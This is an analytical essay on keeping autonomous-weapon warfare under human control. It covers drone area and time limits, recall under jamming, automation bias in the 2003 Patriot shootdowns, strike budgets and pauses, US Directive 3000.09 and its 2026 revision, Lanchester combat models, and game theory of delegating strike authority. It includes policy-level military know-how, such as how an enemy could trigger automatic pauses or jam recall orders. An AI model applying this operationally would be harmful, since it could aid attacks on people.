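Without a radio link, a drone can still enforce limits on area and time by comparing its position with a stored boundary and checking a clock. The area limit is less reliable than the time limit because armies jam and fake satellite navigation signals. A drone with a position error of five kilometres can stray up to five kilometres outside its boundary. Designers also have to decide what the drone does when it cannot determine its position. The safe choice is to crash in a field, but then the enemy can bring it down with a navigation jammer.

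Limits on where weapons may attack are much older than drones. From 1965 President Lyndon Johnson kept most American bombing of North Vietnam away from the Chinese border and the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong, largely because he feared that China would enter the war as it had in Korea. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops but never entered the war openly. It had its own reasons for caution, so the limits may be only part of the explanation. They also allowed North Vietnam to shelter supplies and air defences in the protected areas, which American commanders complained about for years.

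### When the exchange is faster than headquarters

Stopping an exchange takes four steps. Headquarters has to notice that the exchange is growing, decide what to do, transmit the order, and wait for the order to take effect. A commander can keep the exchange below the next threshold only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{effect}} < T,$$

where $T$ is the time left before the exchange reaches that threshold.

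In the earlier strike series with multipliers of 1.1, each side passes 100 strikes in round eight. Suppose that this is the threshold, and that headquarters needs four rounds to be sure the exchange is growing and not levelling off. The other times are invented but not unreasonable:

| Step | A round every ten minutes | A round every day |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (four rounds) | 40 minutes | 4 days |
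| Decide | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Transmit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Take effect (drones already in flight) | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total | 87 minutes | 4 days and 47 minutes |
| Threshold reached after | 80 minutes | 8 days |

With the same staff and radios, headquarters has more than three days to spare in the slow exchange but is seven minutes late in the fast one. Faster rounds shorten the time needed to notice the growth, but the other 47 minutes stay the same. If a round lasts $r$ minutes, headquarters keeps control only when $4r + 47 < 8r$, which requires rounds longer than about 12 minutes.

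An army can shorten these times without replacing anybody. If an automatic alarm flagged the growth after two rounds, the total in the fast exchange would fall to 67 minutes. But if the drones search for two hours after launch and nobody can recall them, the last step takes up to 120 minutes, which the alarm would not shorten. With both the alarm and a 20-minute timer on each drone, the total would fall to 75 minutes. A time limit therefore helps commanders stop the exchange sooner, as well as helping with unwritten limits.

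#### Budgets, rate limits and pauses

Some limits can take effect before headquarters acts. A strike budget caps the number of strikes a unit may launch before someone has to approve more. A rate limit caps the number of strikes per hour or per round. An automatic pause halts attacks for a set time after a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in strikes or the first strike on a new type of target.

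Suppose the northern army sets a budget of 150 strikes. In the growing exchange it will have launched about 110 by the end of round four, so the budget runs out during round five, roughly half an hour before the threshold. The general may still need 30 minutes to decide, but the launchers now stop firing until he does, whereas without a budget the exchange would keep growing in the meantime.

A rate limit can stop the growth even if only one side adopts it. If the northern army never launches more than 40 strikes a round, the southern army's response levels off at 54, because 10 plus 1.1 times 40 is 54. Neither side reaches 100. The drawback is that the northern army takes 54 strikes a round and returns only 40, and its officers will press for a higher limit as long as that continues.

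Both kinds of limit need to distinguish between targets. Otherwise, an army could use its whole budget of 150 on power stations. Separate budgets for different types of target would prevent this, perhaps with the electricity grid's set at zero until a named officer raises it.

The best-known proposal for pauses borrows from stock exchanges. *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, suggests an "escalation metric" based on growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would suspend or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The proposal rests on an analogy, and nobody has tested it. The metric as described would also miss the danger in the substation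 example, where one strike with an ordinary missile crosses a threshold without adding a combatant or a new type of weapon.

An enemy who knows what triggers a pause can trigger it on purpose. If the northern drones stop for 20 minutes whenever strikes rise sharply, a southern general could order a burst of cheap strikes and send his tanks forward while the drones are idle. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that a pause could favour an aggressor and that defenders might lose some engagements. It considers this worth accepting if the pause keeps a skirmish from becoming a wider war, but a government that expects to lose territory during the pause may well disagree.

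The army can limit the harm a pause does to it by exempting its defences. Guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles would keep working, as would weapons used against troops already inside its lines. Only strikes beyond the front would stop. The army can also keep the trigger for the pause secret or change it at random, though the enemy would then find it harder to recognise the pause as restraint.

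A pause can also apply to a single attack. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems that suspend an attack if they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. This disrupts operations far less than stopping a whole force, but it addresses misidentified targets rather than escalation. An enemy could also paint the symbols on a warehouse to protect it from attack.

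### A recall order that cannot arrive

A recall order works only if the weapon receives it. A jammer can block the order by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so that the weapon's receiver cannot pick out the signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if an operator is 20 kilometres from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 2 kilometres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is about 100 times stronger. The link therefore gets worse as the drone flies deeper into enemy territory, where a mistaken strike is most likely to escalate the conflict.

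Changing frequency rapidly or using a directional antenna helps against jamming for a while, and a fibre-optic cable helps as far as it reaches. None of these can guarantee that an order will get through, so the drone's default behaviour matters more than its radio. If the drone attacks unless recalled, jamming prevents the commander from stopping it. If it needs fresh permission every few minutes, the attack ends when jamming blocks that permission.

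During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command required nuclear bomber crews on alert to fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to go on. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore have turned back. The Air Force accepted that some bombers might miss a real war in order to reduce the risk of starting one by mistake.

Armies on the Ukrainian front have an incentive to let drones keep attacking after they lose contact, because jamming is what led these armies to adopt autonomy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. A compromise is to let a drone finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, but not look for another. An earlier version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 imposed this limit, barring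 semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from selecting new targets after losing communications.

The 2023 version does not repeat the rule, but it requires senior officials to review most weapons that have an autonomous mode, and a drone that selects its own targets once it loses contact has such a mode. Officials now decide separately for each weapon instead of applying a fixed rule.

### Approval as a routine

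Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involve the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the software's classification criteria were too broad, that the Patriot crew had trained to react quickly to generic threats, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment to check with anyone else. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software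 would probably have reclassified the Tornado once it changed course.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, the analyst who warned of a "flash war", writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. The officer meant the order as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

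Iraq fired only a few dozen missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one flight in 20,000 as a missile, it would have raised about two false alarms, so even an excellent error rate in testing would have left friendly aircraft in danger. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, blamed a culture in which crews trusted the automation without question, and training that taught drills more than judgement.

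The Patriot crews were under severe time pressure, so these cases do not show what happens to an officer approving his two-hundredth target of the day. Laboratory experiments come closer. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, about 65 per cent followed it, even though the other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

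In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with 558 participants in total. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which were which, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, most participants changed their answer, including decisions to kill, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Students and volunteers are not trained officers, and no one dies if they are wrong. Experience also seems to matter. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. An army that gives its officers a one-day course on a new targeting system may therefore be putting them in the group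 most likely to trust it too much.

Adding a second officer may do little to prevent these errors. In a later experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, pairs made them as often as individuals did. Training people about automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but it did not help them notice problems the computer had missed.

Remedies that change the review task are more promising. Officers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Supervisors can mix known false targets into the list and remove any officer who approves them, much as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons to keep X-ray screeners alert. The army must make sure that no false target reaches a launcher. Commanders can also set a minimum time for each review, longer than the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each Lavender target.

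Reviewing targets takes fewer staff than commanders sometimes suggest. At ten minutes a target, one officer can review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, so 21 officers could review 1,000 targets in one shift, and a large air force can find that many. The delay is a bigger problem, because a vehicle may leave during those ten minutes. A sensible compromise is to give fixed targets such as substations the full review, since they can't move, and to reserve quick approval for weapons and vehicles in the fighting area.

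### Every strike approved, but not the total

A city receives its electricity through three substations and can lose any one of them without a blackout. Three northern officers, each responsible for a different part of the front, find a different substation at the top of their target lists on the same night. Each asks how many homes would lose power and is correctly told that his strike alone would cut off none. All three approve their strikes. By morning the city has no electricity, although nobody made an error, exceeded his authority or decided to black out the city.

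Limits on individual strikes do not prevent escalation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, later said that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians did not need his approval, no matter how many similar strikes took place that week.

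The remedy is for a higher headquarters to review cumulative effects. It needs a running record of what the army has struck and what still works in each network, such as electricity, railways or water. An officer there can require his own approval for a strike on a second substation in any city. He should also be told about the first strike on a new type of target or in a new area, whatever its size, because escalation thresholds usually lie there. In the border-war example, this rule would have alerted him to the repair yard at nine in the morning, before any strike on the power supply.

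Central review is slow, and commanders at the front resent it. President Johnson and his advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam at White House lunches, far from the pilots and the weather they faced. An enemy today can also attack the reviewing headquarters or jam its communications. If the staff there have damage reports that are six hours old, they may approve a strike on a second substation without knowing that the first is already out of action. Strikes that need review should therefore wait if contact is lost, although this gives the enemy a reason to cut it off.

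The review also needs people whose job is to look for such effects. Before the strike on the school at Minab, the Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a 14 October report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described a similar shortage. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, while the department had more than 300 AI projects.

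### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Breaking Defense reported when the directive was released that it bans no particular weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exceptions are supervised defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

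The directive includes several of the remedies discussed above. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend, or else stop or request more instructions. Tests must include an enemy who adapts and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. An approved weapon needs a new review if its designers substantially change its software or intended targets.

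The directive is meant to make "unintended engagements" less likely. It defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and commander's intent allow. A drone hitting a water tank it mistook for a fuel tank is a clear case, unlike the strike on the repair yard, where an officer saw the target and approved it. The directive therefore covers accidental escalation much better than inadvertent escalation.

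It has three further gaps. It exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, probably including the northern army's planning program, although such software is the most likely to drift towards infrastructure. It also exempts cyber operations, where exchanges could be fastest. And target drift need not trigger a new review, because the best-scoring targets can change while the weapon's software and official target list stay the same. The duty to monitor changes in a weapon's surroundings might catch this, if someone does it. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials the auditors surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI projects in service. Those ten projects included decision aids and surveillance tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

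#### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

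The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a limited revision and pointed out that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the only guide outsiders have.

The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new text foresees systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine describes a possible future and does not itself authorise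 any weapon.

Officials still say that little has changed. One told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same.

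Congress may write part of the Pentagon directive's wording into law. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer remove this requirement by revising its directive, but it could still decide what "appropriate" means.

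### Britain's debate about who chooses targets

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor reports that one official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are discussing similar changes.

Britain's written policy was already more flexible than this suggests. A 2022 policy statement called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which it said could mean real-time supervision or control through settings that people choose beforehand. The second option resembles the bounds described above. If Britain drops the requirement that a human choose each target, it could therefore end up with strict limits on area, time and target type, or with hardly any limits, depending on what replaces it.

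The official's remark is probably true, and an enemy's disregard for human approval may give its drones a speed advantage. But British approval is still just as useful for keeping Britain's own strikes below a threshold that Britain does not want to cross. The strike model showed that restraint on one side can stop an exchange from growing even when the other side shows none. The case for dropping the approval requirement is stronger for a drone attacking armoured vehicles at the front, where a few seconds can decide whether it hits anything, than for a missile aimed at a railway bridge.

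### Do machines keep to limits better than soldiers?

Some people expect software to improve control. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot need not shoot first to save itself and does not take revenge for a dead friend. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. The survey is good evidence that people break rules under stress, but it is not evidence of how a robot would have behaved.

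In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a battle in the mountains, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He gave permission to fire, and his men wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there are few things to misidentify. In a city street, a weapon would have to distinguish a child playing by the road from one hiding or planting a bomb.

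His story also partly weakens his argument, since an experienced officer with good information still made the wrong decision. A machine given the same false reports might have made it too. But Ramos and Arkin are partly discussing different abilities. Even if a drone cannot tell a broom from a rifle, it may be very good at staying inside a boundary, and at stopping after 20 minutes or 40 strikes, because fear and anger do not affect its counting.

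Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for limits on things a weapon can measure, such as position, time and number, provided that its sensors work and that the tests included the enemy's jamming and decoys. It is much weaker for limits that depend on meaning, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or whether a strike will look like an attack on a whole population. It also depends on the limit being right. A pilot who sees a school where his orders show a barracks may break off the attack, but a missile whose permitted area includes the school will hit it.

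A software error can also make many drones fail in the same way at once, whereas one frightened soldier may decide badly while the next decides well. If 500 drones carry the same faulty boundary, all 500 can cross the real one on the same morning, and the enemy will see what looks like a planned offensive. An army can reduce this risk by trying each update on a few drones first, as software companies do. But in wartime, a commander whose drones are failing against a new jammer will want them all updated by nightfall.

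## Why rivals delegate anyway, and whether that makes war more likely

Nearly every limit that keeps commanders in control also slows an army down or makes it pass up targets. A government that understands the risk of dropping those limits may still drop them because it expects to fight an enemy that has none. The strength of this pressure depends on how much a few seconds matter in battle and on what each government believes about the other.

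### What a head start is worth

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how losses build up when two forces shoot at each other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives his equations for aimed fire as

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -gG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -rR.$$

$R$ and $G$ are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and $r$ and $g$ are the rates at which each red or green unit destroys enemy units. A destroyed unit stops shooting, so the side that is ahead loses units more slowly and its lead grows. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $rR^2 - gG^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so this result is called the square law.

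If 100 red units fight 100 equally effective green ones, the constant is zero and the two sides wipe each other out. If red destroys 20 green units before green fires, the constant becomes $100^2 - 80^2 = 3{,}600$, so red still has $\sqrt{3{,}600} = 60$ units when the last green one is gone. To make up for the lost 20, each remaining green unit would have to be 56 per cent more effective than a red one.

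Such a head start can be very short. If each unit destroys one enemy unit every 100 seconds on average, a force of 100 destroys one a second. If one side waits 20 seconds for an officer's approval and its enemy doesn't, it loses 20 units before firing its first shot. Even a five-second wait leaves the faster side with 31 survivors when the slower side is wiped out.

These results depend on demanding assumptions. MacKay describes the battle in the model as a constant bloody mêlée. Every unit can see and hit any enemy unit, and switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. No unit hides, retreats or receives reinforcements.

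When gunners instead fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding, they hit fewer targets as fewer remain, and a side's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. Under this linear law, red finishes with 20 survivors, the same number it removed at the start. Drones that blow themselves up probably also come closer to the linear law, since each can destroy at most one target and is lost in the attack.

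Real battles fit the square law badly. MacKay reports that researchers who fitted a more general version to past battles found an enormous variety of best values, which makes it of little use for predicting any particular battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that analysts have also applied Lanchester's model to the war in Ukraine, and calls its results for specific historical engagements unsatisfactory. One analysis of a range of battles, by Dean Hartley, suggests values that make numbers matter even less than in the linear law. Using them for the same battle gives red a much smaller reward:

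| Green units destroyed before green fires | Red survivors, square law | Red survivors, linear law | Red survivors, Hartley's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 6 |

A small advantage in speed therefore helps a great deal in some kinds of fighting and hardly at all in others. Lanchester meant his law for air combat, and it might fit two swarms of reusable armed drones over open sea fairly well. It does not fit infantry dispersed in cellars along the Ukrainian front, and saving seconds makes almost no difference to a strike on a railway bridge. But a general who has seen the 60 survivors in a briefing may want speed in every kind of fighting.

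### Delegation as a game

Game theory describes a choice like this by stating what each side gets from every combination of decisions. Here, each government in the border war decides whether officers must approve every strike or the software may attack by itself. The payoffs below are the northern government's, on an invented scale. The south's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | South keeps approval | South delegates |
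|---|---|---|
| **North keeps approval** | 3 | 1 |
| **North delegates** | 4 | 2 |

If both governments make the same choice, neither has an advantage. Each gets 3 if both keep human approval, because the war is easier to contain, and 2 if both delegate, because the war may escape their control. A government that delegates alone wins the fast engagements and gets 4, while its slower opponent gets 1.

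Whatever the south does, the north gains one point by delegating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the south does not delegate, and 2 instead of 1 if the south does. The same is true for the south, so both delegate and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and understanding the danger does not get the governments out of it, because the danger is already included in the payoffs and is why they get 2 rather than 3 when both delegate.

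*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) uses the same order of preferences in a scenario where a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. A language model wrote the scenario, so it illustrates the dilemma but does not show that any real minister ranks the outcomes this way. The researchers also had the model match AI risks to standard games, and the risks involving several parties fitted an average of three games each.

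Suppose the northern government believes that fast drones would drag it into a wider war even if the south had none, so that delegating alone is worth 2.5 in the table instead of 4. The north now does best by copying the south. It prefers to keep approval if the south does (3 against 2.5) and to delegate if the south delegates (2 against 1). The game is now what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt. Neither side wants to take advantage of the other, so enough trust would solve the problem.

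If $q$ is the probability that the south keeps approval, the north should keep it too when

$$3q + (1-q) > 2.5q + 2(1-q), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Lanchester's law affects how much the north must trust the south before it keeps approval itself. If the slower side would lose its whole force, being caught out might be worth −1 instead of 1, and the north would then have to be at least 86 per cent sure that the south will keep approval. In the prisoner's dilemma no degree of trust is enough, because even if the north is certain that the south will keep approval, it does best by delegating and getting 4.

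Outsiders can't easily tell which game two governments are playing. The British official who said that adversaries won't care about a human in the loop was expressing a low $q$, which is a reason to delegate in both games. The games differ in whether a government would still want to delegate if it were sure that its rival would not. American officials sometimes sound as if they would. In a letter to industry quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, the two leaders of the Pentagon's main drone initiative promise "a new generational advantage" from adapting faster than adversaries, but they were writing about how quickly the United States develops and buys weapons, not about who approves a strike.

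Rivals can also fail to cooperate in an assurance game, where trust would be enough. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 language models scenarios of both kinds. On average, the models chose the option that was best for both sides in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and only 57 per cent of the assurance games. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Governments may behave differently from language models, but if a ministry asked a model for advice, the advice might depend more on which model it used than on which game it was in.

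The table simplifies in two important ways. Governments can revise their decision every week, which lets them reward a rival's restraint if they can see it. They also don't have to delegate everything. A navy can let its guns shoot down missiles automatically and still require an officer's approval for a strike on a port, while losing little of the speed that matters most.

### The fear of being struck first

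The economist Thomas Schelling described a related problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who is also holding one. Both would most like the burglar to just leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and may shoot first to save himself. The man knows this, and the burglar knows that he knows it, so either may fire because he fears the other is scared enough to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

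The assurance game shows how rivals can end up delegating without any ill will. The northern government is 80 per cent sure that the south wants to keep human approval, well above the two-thirds it needs to do the same. Then its intelligence service reports that southern ministers are only 60 per cent sure that the north wants to keep it. At 60 per cent the south does better to delegate, so the north should expect that and delegate first. Learning of the south's doubts changes the north's decision, even though neither government wanted to delegate and the north is still 80 per cent sure of what the south wants.

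Autonomy makes this worse by giving each side less time to notice that the other is backing away. People had that time during the Cold War. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. Software that misclassified one in a thousand of these alarms as real, and had authority to respond, would probably have launched an attack in those eight years. No state is known to have given software that authority over nuclear weapons. Drones along a border would produce many more alarms than missile-warning radars do, although one mistaken drone attack would do far less harm than one mistaken nuclear launch.

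The fear depends on how much a surprise attack could destroy. In Lanchester's model, the whole advantage of striking first comes from destroying 20 units at the start, so an attacker who cannot find them gains nothing by going first. This is why Schelling and others valued nuclear forces that could survive an attack, such as submarines. Drones hidden in hundreds of small launchers would be similarly reassuring, whereas aircraft parked in the open are tempting targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones in lorries to the edges of Russian bomber bases and, by American estimates, destroyed about ten aircraft. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, so this was not an autonomous attack, but it showed every air force that drones launched from a few lorries could destroy its parked aircraft.

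### The case that autonomy destabilises

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made an early version of the case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They argued that armies can easily copy the technology, so it will spread and fuel arms races. In a crisis, two swarms operating close together would have to react to signs of attack within seconds, and nobody could have tested beforehand how they would react to each other.

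In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz focused on the fear of losing quickly. A government that expects autonomous weapons to end a war very quickly has a reason to escalate early. It also can't count the enemy's algorithms the way it counts tanks, so it may prepare for much better ones than the enemy has.

Riley Simmons-Edler and three colleagues added a political argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). Sending machines instead of soldiers lowers the domestic political risk of starting a war. They expect this to cause more small conflicts, each of which could grow into a larger one.

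The speed argument is supported mostly by theory, along with analogies such as the stock market crash of 2010 and the RAND game in which fast machines led players to escalate inadvertently. No war is known to have started because an autonomous weapon fired. This is only mildly reassuring, because few armies have had such weapons for long and no two nuclear powers have faced each other with large numbers of them.

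Real incidents offer some support for the political argument, although they involve remotely controlled aircraft. The Forge describes how a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in 2023 while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The article infers that Russian commanders took the risk because there was no crew to kill. This is plausible, but the United States did not retaliate militarily, so the incident is equally good evidence that a drone can be lost without escalation.

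### The case that it may calm a crisis

The same incident supports the opposite case, which rests on the fact that governments do not have to avenge machines. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, teams that lost a drone proposed no retaliatory strikes. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump ordered strikes, but The Forge reports that he cancelled them less than an hour before they were due. He said publicly that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American cyber operators attacked Iranian radars and missile batteries instead, so the confrontation still spread to cyberspace.

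Milder reactions make escalation less likely and more frequent provocations make it more likely, so the overall risk depends on both the number of confrontations and how dangerous each one is. If crewed patrols lead to ten confrontations a year and one in ten escalates, there is one escalation a year. If drones reduce the danger to one in 50, they still lead to more escalations once there are more than 50 confrontations a year. Nobody has good figures for the number of confrontations or the share that escalate.

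A second argument is that autonomous weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, which is largely true for the side that uses them. But wars are not yet fought mainly between machines. Both armies in Ukraine use drones in enormous numbers, and both still lose thousands of people a month. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in the Reuters report *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, published in The Straits Times.

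The most interesting argument for stability is that drones strengthen defence. Kempkey and colleagues point out that cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults in Ukraine. If attackers expect to lose most of their vehicles before reaching the enemy's lines, a surprise attack is less tempting and the defender has less to fear. This evidence comes from an actual war and the effect is large, but it covers only ground assaults. Drones in the same war have also been effective against oil refineries and airfields hundreds of kilometres away, so a defender who is safe from tanks may still worry about attacks on its power grid.

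The two sides are partly discussing different weapons. Most of the evidence that crises stay calm comes from remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilots have time to ask for instructions, whereas the argument about speed concerns weapons that act without further instructions. The optimists have much better evidence on the narrower question of whether losing machines provokes governments less than losing people does.

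### The race as it stands

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer. It would join the 11 existing combatant commands that run American operations by region or function. He argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Owen West, a former energy trader who had been running the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the interim team preparing the command.

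*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment worth more than the weapons spent on it. This is an attrition score expressed in money. The memo concerns an organisation, and nobody has announced software that uses such a score to choose targets. If such software existed, a $50,000 drone that burned a $5 million transformer would earn a ratio of 100 to one.

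Funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare plans is uncertain. The Pentagon wants to spend nearly $55 billion on its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, citing Breaking Defense. That would be less than 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget requested for 2027, but Congress has approved neither sum. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the command's start-up money depends on a separate budget bill whose passage is in doubt. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has said that this $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" and suggested a version with about $100 billion for defence, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*.

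Congress is also divided over the command itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would create one (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*), but *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* (Defense Daily) describes support for it in the final bill as shaky. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs a statute. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig says the president can set one up under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although its special powers over budgets and buying may need new legislation (*Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). The most likely result is a command with less money and authority than Hegseth wants. The US Army is meanwhile setting up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army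 to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Both now routinely use AI guidance, though Russia depends heavily on other countries for its drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite estimates that China supplies 80 per cent of the drones' critical electronics, and report that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Iranian-designed long-range attack drones.

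China is the hardest to assess. In its 2019 defence white paper, it said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and its companies show swarming drones and drone-carrying aircraft at air shows. The government publishes no figure for autonomous weapons to compare with the American $55 billion. Horowitz argues that such ignorance is itself a cause of arms races, because American planners will tend to assume the worst.

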